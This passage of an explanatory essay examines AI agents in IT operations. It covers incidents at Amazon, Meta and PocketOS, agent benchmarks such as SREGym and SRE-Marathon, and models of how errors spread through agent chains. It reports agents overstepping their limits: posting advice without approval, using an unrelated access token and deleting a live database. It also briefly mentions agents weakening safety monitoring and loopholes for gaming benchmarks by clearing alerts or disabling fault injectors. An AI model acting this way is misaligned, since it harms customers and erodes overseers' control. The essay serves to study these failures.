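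Amazon rejects the conclusion that AI caused these outages. It says they were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. It describes the meeting where staff discussed them as a routine weekly review. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement and that the newspaper has corrected some of its initial assertions.

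Amazon and the newspaper agree that an AI tool played a part in at least one outage. Amazon has not said which one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool's bad advice contributed to the six-hour failure or to a much smaller one. Whether the cause was "unrelated to AI", as Amazon stated, depends on what counts as a cause. Amazon's systems let one team's mistake spread too far, which would be a weakness whatever led to the mistake. But the engineer was following the tool's advice, so a complete account of the incident has to include that advice.

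A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was inaccurate, and for almost two hours Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report, and described a "rogue AI agent" that had triggered a security alert by acting without approval.

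Meta confirmed the incident but described the agent's role more narrowly. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question, as a human could have done. The employee knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot. Clayton said that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks, and that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

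Clayton is right that the agent changed no permissions itself, but it removed an opportunity for review by posting its answer to the forum. The answer was meant only for the engineer who asked for it, and The Verge points out that a human might have tested it further before sharing it. It is unclear whether the engineer meant to post it. Like the Teams messages that Azure SRE Agent can send without approval, the post changed no system itself, but it caused the exposure once somebody acted on it.

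### Agents that made the change themselves

In the next two cases, an AI agent carried out a change without anyone approving that specific change. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes Amazon's reply to the first case and the Financial Times report on it, which drew on four people familiar with the matter. According to the newspaper, an AWS system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

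Employees also told the newspaper about another outage, which involved a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said engineers in these incidents had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon responded that the December interruption was user error. An engineer's role had the wrong access settings, and the company says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the event had interrupted a single service and "not AWS generally". Amazon also told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, and that the involvement of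 AI tools was a coincidence.

Amazon also disputes the second outage. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes the company as calling the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on an internal service.

Both explanations of the Cost Explorer outage can be true. The engineer's broad permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro decided to delete it. Amazon's comparison with other tools holds for the permissions, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer might not have chosen to, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement to The Decoder that Kiro made that choice. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common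 with AI tools, but it published no figures with that statement.

The second case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Aquino (2026) interviewed its founder, Jeremy Crane, for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the service. The agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a delete command. The volume held the live database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

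The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup because Railway stored the newer ones in the volume that the agent had deleted. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

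Crane blames two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands did not stop this one. Railway's API accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation, and the token, which Crane had created to manage domain names, could delete anything. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions.

Railway's account differs on that point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to one workspace or project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the older interface the agent used deleted them immediately. The deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway had kept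 separate off-site copies for disasters and eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms the recovery and interprets Railway's account as accepting some of the blame.

When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to an accusing question, and a plausible explanation may not match the process that produced the command. The search for a token and the delete command are firmer evidence. One rule the agent quoted was narrower than the confession suggests, since it prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and did not mention databases.

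Of these cases, PocketOS comes closest to a chain in which an AI's decision becomes an action with no person in between. The agent diagnosed a problem, chose a remedy and sent it to an automated system at another company, Railway. That system checked only that the token was valid before carrying out the remedy. It was a conventional program, so even in this case no AI received another AI's recommendation. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while following routine instructions.

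### What incident reports cannot show

The largest study of automation across many incidents comes from The VOID (2024), a database of public reports on software failures at just under 600 companies. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) describes the method. The researchers searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm" (a flood of repeated requests to a struggling service). They found 459 reports and narrowed these to 189 for close analysis. They then recorded what automation had done in each incident, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it.

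Automation often played more than one of these roles in the same incident, as the health checker did at AWS. People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents involving automation. The overall failure rate of automatic repair could be much lower, because the VOID can study only what companies choose to publish, and a failover that works leaves them no incident to report. For example, if a company's automation meets 2,000 faults, it might fix 1,980 without an incident. If the other 20 become public incidents and people have to step in for 15, they intervene in 75% of the published incidents but less than 1% of the faults.

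The same gap prevents anyone from calculating a failure rate for AI agents, which requires the number of changes that agents attempted as well as the number that went wrong. Microsoft's total of 35,000 incidents mitigated by Azure SRE Agent excludes attempts that failed or made matters worse. The four AI cases could come from thousands of automated changes or from many millions, and the two would support very different decisions about how much authority to give an agent.

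The sample also depends on how cases become public. AWS and Cloudflare could hardly have hidden outages that their customers noticed at once. The Kiro and Meta stories came from insiders, and Crane told the PocketOS story himself. Similar mistakes at companies where nobody talked to a reporter are missing. But minor failures become newsworthy when AI is involved. An interruption to one cost-reporting tool in one region, which prompted no customer inquiries, would probably have attracted little attention if an engineer had typed the commands. Underreporting hides some AI incidents, while the extra attention exaggerates AI's share of the incidents people hear about, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

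Databases built from news coverage inherit these biases. The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta, *Incident 1471*, describes the events as alleged and is based on a single report, the article in The Verge, which followed The Information's. Together, the three sources contain one investigation and Meta's response to it.

Statements about cause need similar care. Nash, who founded The VOID, told InfoQ that incident reports still name human error as a primary cause even though failures in complex software have many contributing factors. Nash (2022) also warned in *Tales from the VOID* that searching for a single root cause can make people less willing to admit mistakes. Amazon and Meta both pointed to a person's error in cases where an AI tool had also contributed, and that choice bears on who should answer for the harm. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation.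 GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* called Amazon's first rebuttal unusually pointed, and Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, saw publishing such rebuttals as a shift from informing to "coping". A company's interest in an explanation doesn't make it false, and the anonymous employees on the other side may have had grievances.

There is no confirmed failure in which one AI acted on another's recommendation, but it is hard to know why. Such chains may rarely fail, or few companies may yet run them without a person's approval. Investigators may also stop before they trace a failure back to the recommendation. Suppose a deployment agent raises a cache limit on another system's recommendation, and the database runs out of memory. The log will show that the deployment agent made the change, and an engineer can end the outage by restoring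 the old limit without finding out which system recommended raising it.

It is also a mistake to suspect AI in every large failure. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda describes two outages from a single week in November 2026. On the 12th, Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day. Microsoft initially said that a network capacity upgrade had introduced a fault, which had no effect until a later network change exposed it. The company also said that AI agents were not involved. On the 13th, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the country for more than four hours. A contractor had been replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when a router flooded others in the air traffic control system, and the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network. Three days earlier, the agency had extended SMART, an AI system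 for planning air traffic, to the whole country. Officials did not link SMART to the failure, though the timing made it easy to suspect.

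## How often is the first recommendation wrong?

In tests released in May 2026, AI agents misdiagnosed between 27% and 62% of staged faults, depending on the agent and the conditions. Researchers cannot calculate such a rate from incident reports, so they break test systems on purpose and therefore know how many faults there were and what caused each one. These benchmarks are the best evidence of how often the first step in a chain is wrong, although none of them ran on a company's live service.

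### How the benchmarks work

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on small web applications, including a social network and a hotel-booking site. Simulated customers send requests to the applications, which run on Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts, restarts and moves the parts of a service. The researchers then inject a fault. In one of the 90 problems, they give the social network's user service the wrong port number. The agent can run commands and read metrics, logs and traces. It submits a written diagnosis, tries to repair the service, and reports when it has finished.

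Kubernetes fixes some problems automatically, so an injected fault may disappear before the agent can find it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, includes a fault only after a check confirms that it took effect.

In SREGym, a language model grades each diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, its verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time. The test for repairs is stricter, with a program checking whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy again.

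Clark and colleagues took 34 of their problems from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench. AIOpsLab splits each failure into four tasks (detection, localisation, root-cause analysis and repair) and scores them independently. In a real incident, a mistake in one task affects the next, so an agent that scores well on all four may still be unable to handle the whole incident.

### Scores in 2026

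Figures from older models still circulate. Budichenko's talk for practitioners, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, quotes a best accuracy of 11.34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, achieved this on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 recorded failures. That figure is outdated, but *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of the OpenRCA cases. Yun and Lee (2026) ran five models on all 335 failures and sorted the mistakes into 12 types. The mistakes arose both in single agents' reasoning and in communication between agents.

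On SREGym, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6%. Stratus, an agent built for operations that can undo a failed repair and try again, had the best repair rate with the same model, 78.5%. No agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault in more than 60.7% of its runs. Each problem was also run with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. Diagnosis got worse for every agent, and Claude Code's rate fell to 62.6%. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In several runs they found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit the harmless disturbance they were investigating.

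Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis alone, using 59 snapshots of Kubernetes incidents. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes. An agent that names the faulty network policy and one healthy service gets 50%. When the benchmark launched in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%.

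Because this scoring rule penalizes naming extra causes, the leading model may have found every true cause in more than 56% of its attempts. The penalty makes sense for a chain, where the next system might "repair" a healthy service that was wrongly named. Longer investigations didn't reliably help. At launch, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%.

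In both of these tests the agent is told from the start that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does not provide that information. Its agents receive a growing list of alerts from 44 fixed rules and must work out which alerts belong to the same fault. About 60 faults arrive within an hour, with around six active at once. Each lasts between four and twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it, and the agent gets one turn every two minutes.

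| Test | Linking alerts to a fault | Diagnosis | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and colleagues, May 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5) | Not scored | 38–73% | 40–79% |
| Artificial Analysis, current leaderboard (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not scored | 56% (best score) | Not tested |
| Tian and colleagues, September 2026 (Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna) | 9–78% | 0–49% | 0–2.3% |

A fixed script that used no language model had the highest repair rate in SRE-Marathon, 2.4%, and came second in the overall ranking. Repair rates were low partly because of the time limit. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct rollback about two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect. Tian and colleagues designed the schedule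 to strain the agents, not to imitate a typical hour. In shorter runs with only five faults, one simple agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full run.

Detection may be a weakness even without such pressure. *DevOps-Gym*, which draws more than 700 tasks from real Java and Go projects, found that leading agents could not handle its monitoring tasks. Newer models may do better on all of these tests. SRE-Marathon also kept each run under $8, less than a company would spend during a serious outage.

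### Right repairs after wrong diagnoses

On SREGym, agents that had submitted a wrong diagnosis still repaired the service in 22% to 62% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no added noise, Stratus made a correct diagnosis and a successful repair in about 55% of runs. In another 24%, it repaired the service despite a wrong diagnosis. Those runs made up roughly 30% of its successful repairs.

Clark and colleagues saw two ways an agent could fix a failure after misdiagnosing it. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to a standard remedy, which worked whatever the cause. Other times it noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Stratus made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

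The repair rates therefore overstate how often the first proposed change is right, because the benchmark counts a repair as successful even if earlier attempts failed. The agent that made the diagnosis also sees the result of each repair. In the online shop, the diagnosing agent hands its recommendation to a deployment agent and may never learn the result, in which case it couldn't correct itself as Stratus could.

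A correct diagnosis can also rest on luck. *DataTrace* cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests had reached the right patch through chaotic or unverified steps. It also cites the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, on which a large share of correct identifications lacked supporting evidence. An agent that guessed right may guess wrong when the next fault looks similar, and its success rate does not show this risk.

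### When the alarm clears

A program that simply keeps restarting parts of the service can clear the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. An agent could also find the fault injector in ITBench or AIOpsLab and switch it off. SREGym closes both loopholes by hiding its injector and testing the service itself instead of the alert.

Live services can have the first loophole too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's AI Operator finishes working on an incident if the alert clears after a repair. Suppose an agent restarts the shop's slow database. The restart kills the query that was reading the whole order table, so response times recover and the alert clears. But customers who were paying at that moment lose their orders, and the slow query returns the next time somebody opens the page that runs it.

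SRE-Marathon measured damage to customers by comparing each run with one in which no agent intervened. With Kimi K2.5, four of the AI agents increased failed or slow traffic by 24% to 50%. The largest increase came from an agent with the second-best diagnosis rate in the whole test. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four agents reduced the damage. Each result averages runs on only three applications, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but the results show that a good diagnosis rate doesn't guarantee harmless repairs.

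One agent, when run with GPT-5.6 Luna, also made about 35% of its changes to services that the fault could not have affected.

### Reports from live services

Results in production reports look much better than benchmark results, but they measure different things. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a chain of four agents that repairs faults in a major cloud provider's network. An intake agent classifies the incident, a planning agent identifies the likely cause and writes a repair plan, an execution agent carries out the plan, and a verification agent checks the result and triggers a rollback if necessary. The chain runs without human involvement for approved categories of incident.

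According to Malik's June 2026 account, the system resolves more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. It takes unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and none of those actions had an effect visible to customers. Malik works at Microsoft Azure Networking and writes as an insider.

The paper reports neither the number of incidents nor the share of the network's incidents that fall into the well-understood categories. If 40% did, a 90% success rate would mean the system resolves 36% of all incidents. Malik leaves rare and novel failures to human experts. The 5% figure counts only repairs made when nothing needed repairing. It excludes wrong repairs for real faults, the error that matters most when one agent acts on another's diagnosis.

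The team that runs the servers behind AWS's Kiro gives its own agent much less authority. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes, the agent had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity change and posted this diagnosis with its evidence and a suggested next step. The engineer on call decided what to do.

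Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the Kiro agent's tool calls only read data. On SREGym, where agents also had to make repairs, read-only Kubernetes commands accounted for 60% to 72% of calls. The Kiro figure shows how rarely the agent could have changed anything directly, but it doesn't measure accuracy. An agent can reach a wrong diagnosis just by reading data, and the harm comes when somebody acts on it.

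The closest figure to an error rate is "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs". That could mean 200 corrections in 9,000 runs (about 2%) or 900 in 2,000 (45%). The corrections cover only the mistakes that an engineer noticed and recorded. The team also has a commercial interest in the agent's reputation, because the agent runs on a product that AWS sells to customers.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for failures in the system that builds and tests the company's code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The article, which also promotes the product, says that Claude "doesn’t always get it right the first time" but does not report how often it is wrong.

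Google ran the most rigorous of these production measurements. It compared incidents in which engineers received an AI-generated hypothesis with incidents in which they did not, and found that the hypothesis cut the average time to contain the problem by 10%. This is good evidence that the advice helps on average, though the average can include incidents in which a wrong hypothesis delayed an engineer by an hour. Google also scores AI Operator's proposed repairs every night against past incidents. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the exact details, such as the program and version to roll back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the resulting accuracy.

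### Rare and compound failures

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to every alert first, because companies set their alarms to go off rarely to avoid waking engineers, and so miss early signs of trouble. An agent could examine thousands of weak signals, close the false alarms, investigate the real problems and propose fixes with the evidence attached. It would call an engineer only when it "genuinely cannot figure something out". Tane suggests starting with one noisy alert and counting how often, over two weeks, engineers reach a conclusion that the agent did not. Tane is building a company, polylane, on this idea.

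A day later, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, accepted in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents would fix many problems but doubted that they would call for help in time. Hochstein expects that an agent will one day attempt a repair during an incident too complex for it and make matters worse. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done, possibly while it kept making changes. Tane's plan would avoid this when fixes arrive as pull requests, because a person must approve them, but it also allows automated fixes, which are the ones that worry Hochstein.

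The benchmarks offer some support for this worry. Thirteen of SREGym's problems involve kinds of failure that its predecessors lacked, such as hardware faults and several faults at once. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired the failure in 28.2% of runs on these problems, compared with 60.8% on the older ones. Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 15.4%, compared with 57.8%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is only 39 runs per agent, and Claude Code did better on the same problems with noise, at 48.7%.

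In one of these problems, a disk intermittently fails to return data. Stratus and Claude Code diagnosed a fault in the application's code in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. If another agent had acted on that diagnosis, it would have changed working software while the disk continued to fail.

Another problem resembles the overload that outlasted the original fault at AWS in October 2025. Clark and colleagues set a hotel-booking application to give up on internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retry them up to 30 times. They then sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded its processors. After the overload ended, the retries alone kept the application from recovering. In problems of this type, agents usually found the bad settings, but none identified both the settings and the shortage of resources that together caused the collapse.

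Even these problems are simpler than the incidents Hochstein has in mind. Researchers can't grade an answer unless they already know the cause, so they can only include failures that somebody already understands. SRE-Marathon includes faults according to how common each type is in a large cloud service. Several of the faults overlap, but each has a single cause. Its largest application has 41 services. The AWS outage spread through several services, each with its own automation.

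Tane and Hochstein disagree most about whether an agent will recognise a problem it should leave to a person. SREGym and SRE-Marathon score diagnosis and repair, but neither gives an agent credit for calling an engineer instead of attempting a repair it cannot justify.

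## When does an error grow along the chain, and when does it die out?

When one system makes a wrong recommendation, the next system in the chain may correct it, repeat it or add a mistake of its own, and one harmful change may set off several more or none. A few simple models show which quantities determine whether an error grows or dies out. The worked examples use invented inputs, so they show how a result depends on its inputs, not how often real chains fail.

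### Repair and harm at each step

Suppose a plan passes from agent to agent and is either correct or wrong after each one. Let c be the chance that it is correct. The harm rate, h, is the share of correct inputs that an agent makes wrong. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong inputs that it makes correct, which differs from the repair scores in benchmarks such as SREGym, where an agent fixes a broken service. After one more agent, the chance is

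c(next) = c(1 − h) + (1 − c)r

The first term covers correct plans that stay correct, and the second covers wrong plans that the agent fixes.

If nothing is repaired, the chance that the plan is right can only shrink. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a run of 69 steps, each 99% reliable, has less than an even chance of being error-free. In the online shop, suppose the first diagnosis is right 95% of the time and each later step has a harm rate of 2%. After five such steps, the plan is right 86% of the time if r is 0, 89% if r is 0.1, and 96% if r is 0.5.

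As the chain gets longer, c approaches r/(r + h), the point where repairs and new errors balance. With r = 0.1, that is 83% whatever the starting accuracy. Five steps lower the accuracy of a diagnosis from 95% to 89%, but would raise it from 70% to 76%. Extra agents therefore help most when the first diagnosis is poor, and they can make a good one worse. To keep the shop's plans at 95%, each step would need a repair rate of 0.38, which is 19 times the harm rate. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports repair rates of about 1% to 10% and harm rates of 0.25% to 1.9%, depending on the model and its role.

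Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to models that repeatedly correct their own answers in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched the models' accuracy over five rounds, across eight models and eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value. But these were older models answering the same question repeatedly, so the two rates were unlikely to change much. In an operations chain, each handoff may involve a different system with different rates.

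Even perfect checks leave some errors in a chain's output. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a chain in which every step can add a fresh error and a check can catch only errors from earlier steps. With no checks, a long enough chain ends up wrong every time, however rare fresh errors are. With perfect checks, the share of wrong outputs equals the rate of fresh errors, because errors added at the last step go unchecked.

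To repair an error, an agent must also notice that its input is wrong and then find the right answer. If it notices 60% of wrong recommendations and replaces 30% of those correctly, r is 0.18. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured the two steps separately on maths and science questions, using older models such as GPT-4.1. Between 53% and 94% of the revised answers were wrong, depending on the model and test.

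A chain can improve answers in one way while making them worse in another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three models. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The formula assumes that a later step can still repair a mistake, which is no longer true once an agent has deleted a database and its backups. Wang and colleagues add a state for irreversible failure. In their example, an error-free run has a 3% chance of developing an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided irreversible failure if nothing repairs errors, compared with about 60% if each step repairs a quarter of them. In both cases, the share falls towards zero as the run continues.

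### One change that sets off several

A cascade is a failure in which one error causes further errors in systems that would otherwise have worked. Suppose each harmful change triggers k further actions, and each of those is harmful with probability q. One harmful change then leads to kq more on average, which lead to (kq)² more, and so on. If kq is below 1, the expected total, including the original change, is 1/(1 − kq).

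If the shop's harmful cache change triggers three reactions and each has a 20% chance of doing harm, the expected total is 2.5 harmful changes. Raising q by half, to 30%, quadruples the expected total to 10, and at one in three it has no limit. By the same formula, the selling program in the 2010 Flash Crash could not have escalated without limit in response to its own sales alone, since kq was only 0.09.

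Few cascades are close to the average size of 10 harmful changes. With k = 3 and q = 0.3, about half end after one or two harmful changes, but more than 1% exceed 100. A company could see dozens of small incidents end quickly and conclude that its agents are safe, even though most of the expected damage comes from rare, large cascades it has not yet seen.

Engineers have used this model, known as a branching process, to study power cuts. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes*, fitted it to simulated blackouts on a test grid. When they included the ways different kinds of outage cause one another, their estimate put the grid closer to the threshold. A team that counts only the changes its own agents set off could underestimate kq in the same way. A cascade below the threshold always dies out, and one above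 it can also die out by chance.

The threshold matters even more when agents create other agents and give them authority to act. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes agents that only explore in a sandbox, where they cannot cause the harm in question, from agents that can make irreversible changes. Suppose each agent with authority creates three others, each of which may also receive authority, and each agent with authority has a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a catastrophe. Under Wang's formulas, the risk for the whole tree is about 0.025% if the chance of receiving authority is 20%, and about 1.7%, roughly 70 times as high, if the chance is one in three. An operator can therefore let many agents search for solutions as long as few of them receive authority.

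Adding connections does not always make an error spread further. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim among six copies of the model grok-4.3. Each listener adopted it about a third of the time, so the average number of first adopters rose from 0.67 with two listeners to 1.67 with five, as kq predicts. But in the tasks that the researchers followed to the end, only a third of the other agents in the fully connected group adopted the claim, although kq was above 1. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of independent listeners, whereas this group had only six agents, all copies of one model. The paper also shows that if an agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its listeners, adding listeners lowers q by the same factor that it raises k, so the threshold does not change.

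Agents may also drop an error after adopting it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model this in *From Spark to Fire*. In their model, an error grows at first if its chance of spreading, multiplied by a measure of how connected the agents are, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it. When they fitted the model to groups of collaborating agents, the drop rate was between 0 and 2.5% per round, so this did little to slow the spread.

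### Repairs for faults that aren't there

An automatic repair can also start a cascade when nothing is wrong. Monitoring software checks a service thousands of times a day and nearly always finds it healthy. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault, and the monitor detects 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of checks on a healthy service. In 100,000 checks, it catches 99 of 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. If every alarm starts a repair, only 99 of the 1,098 repairs, or 9%, address a real fault.

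If 2% of unnecessary repairs break something, those 999 repairs cause about 20 new faults. In October 2025, false alarms from AWS's health checker caused this kind of damage by taking healthy capacity out of service.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used this calculation to argue that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful an alarm can be. In the example above, catching every fault would raise the share of justified repairs from 9.0% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. In Axelsson's own example, a small computer network produced a million records on an average day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

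Benchmarks can hide this problem because faults are so common in them. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, test how well language models spot anomalies in operations logs, and half of their examples are anomalies. At that rate, 99% of the alarms from the monitor above would be real. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates how the failure rate affects a detector of failing AI agents. The detector's alarms were almost always right in tests where 87% of runs failed, but only a quarter would be right if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed.

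The share of false alarms depends on what triggers the repair. According to *AlertGuardian* (2026), some systems at a large internet company raise tens of thousands of alerts a day even when nothing has failed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. But in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), only 11% of the incidents that monitors detected were false alarms. Incidents have probably been through some filtering that raw alerts have not, so an agent that waits for an incident should make far fewer unnecessary repairs than one that reacts to every alert.

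### Two agents that undo each other

The shop's capacity agent and cost agent can work against each other even when they share a target. Suppose the target is 64 gigabytes of memory for a database machine. The capacity agent adds memory when its reading is below 64, and the cost agent removes memory when its reading is above 64. Each corrects the full difference between its reading and 64. After the cache grows, the machine has 48 gigabytes, 16 too few. If the readings are up to date, the capacity agent adds 16 and both agents stop.

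Now suppose the readings arrive one round late. The capacity agent adds 16 gigabytes, but its next reading still shows 48, so it adds another 16 and takes the machine to 80. When the cost agent sees 80, it removes 16. Its next reading also shows 80, so it removes 16 more. The machine is back at 48, and the cycle repeats until somebody intervenes.

| Round | One round late, whole gap | One round late, half the gap | Two rounds late, whole gap |
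| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48 GB | 48 GB | 48 GB |
| 1 | 64 | 56 | 64 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | 96 |
| 4 | 64 | 68 | 96 |
| 5 | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| 6 | 48 | 64 | 48 |
| 7 | 64 | 63 | 16 |

A smaller step lets the machine settle, because each agent does less damage before it sees the effect of its last change. A longer delay makes the swings grow. When readings arrive two rounds late, the agents cut the machine to 16 gigabytes by round 7, which is too little even for the 24-gigabyte cache. In this model, agents with a one-round delay settle if they close less than the whole gap each time. With a two-round delay they must close less than about 62% of it, and with a three-round delay less than about 45%. However, smaller steps also slow the response to a real shortage.

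The model assumes steady demand, a shared target and no limits on machine size. In practice, size limits would cap the swings but not stop them. An agent can avoid the problem by waiting until its last change shows up in the readings, as Google's AI Operator does when it pauses after a repair. This works only if the other agents wait too. Fresh readings won't help if the agents have conflicting targets. If a capacity agent requires at least 64 gigabytes and a cost agent allows at most 48, they will keep resizing the machine back and forth indefinitely.

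*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) analyses a similar pair in a mobile network. One agent reserves spare capacity to keep response times short, and the other removes it to save energy. According to the analysis, the two never settle if their readings are late and each reaction provokes a larger one from the other agent. The paper leaves a systematic test of delays and step sizes to future work.

In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro describes a hypothetical database outage in which one agent doubles capacity, another starts to consolidate the database to save money, and a third sends it more traffic. He adds that better reasoning may not prevent such a conflict, because an agent often cannot tell whether another agent's change was a decision or a mistake.

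### Shared blind spots

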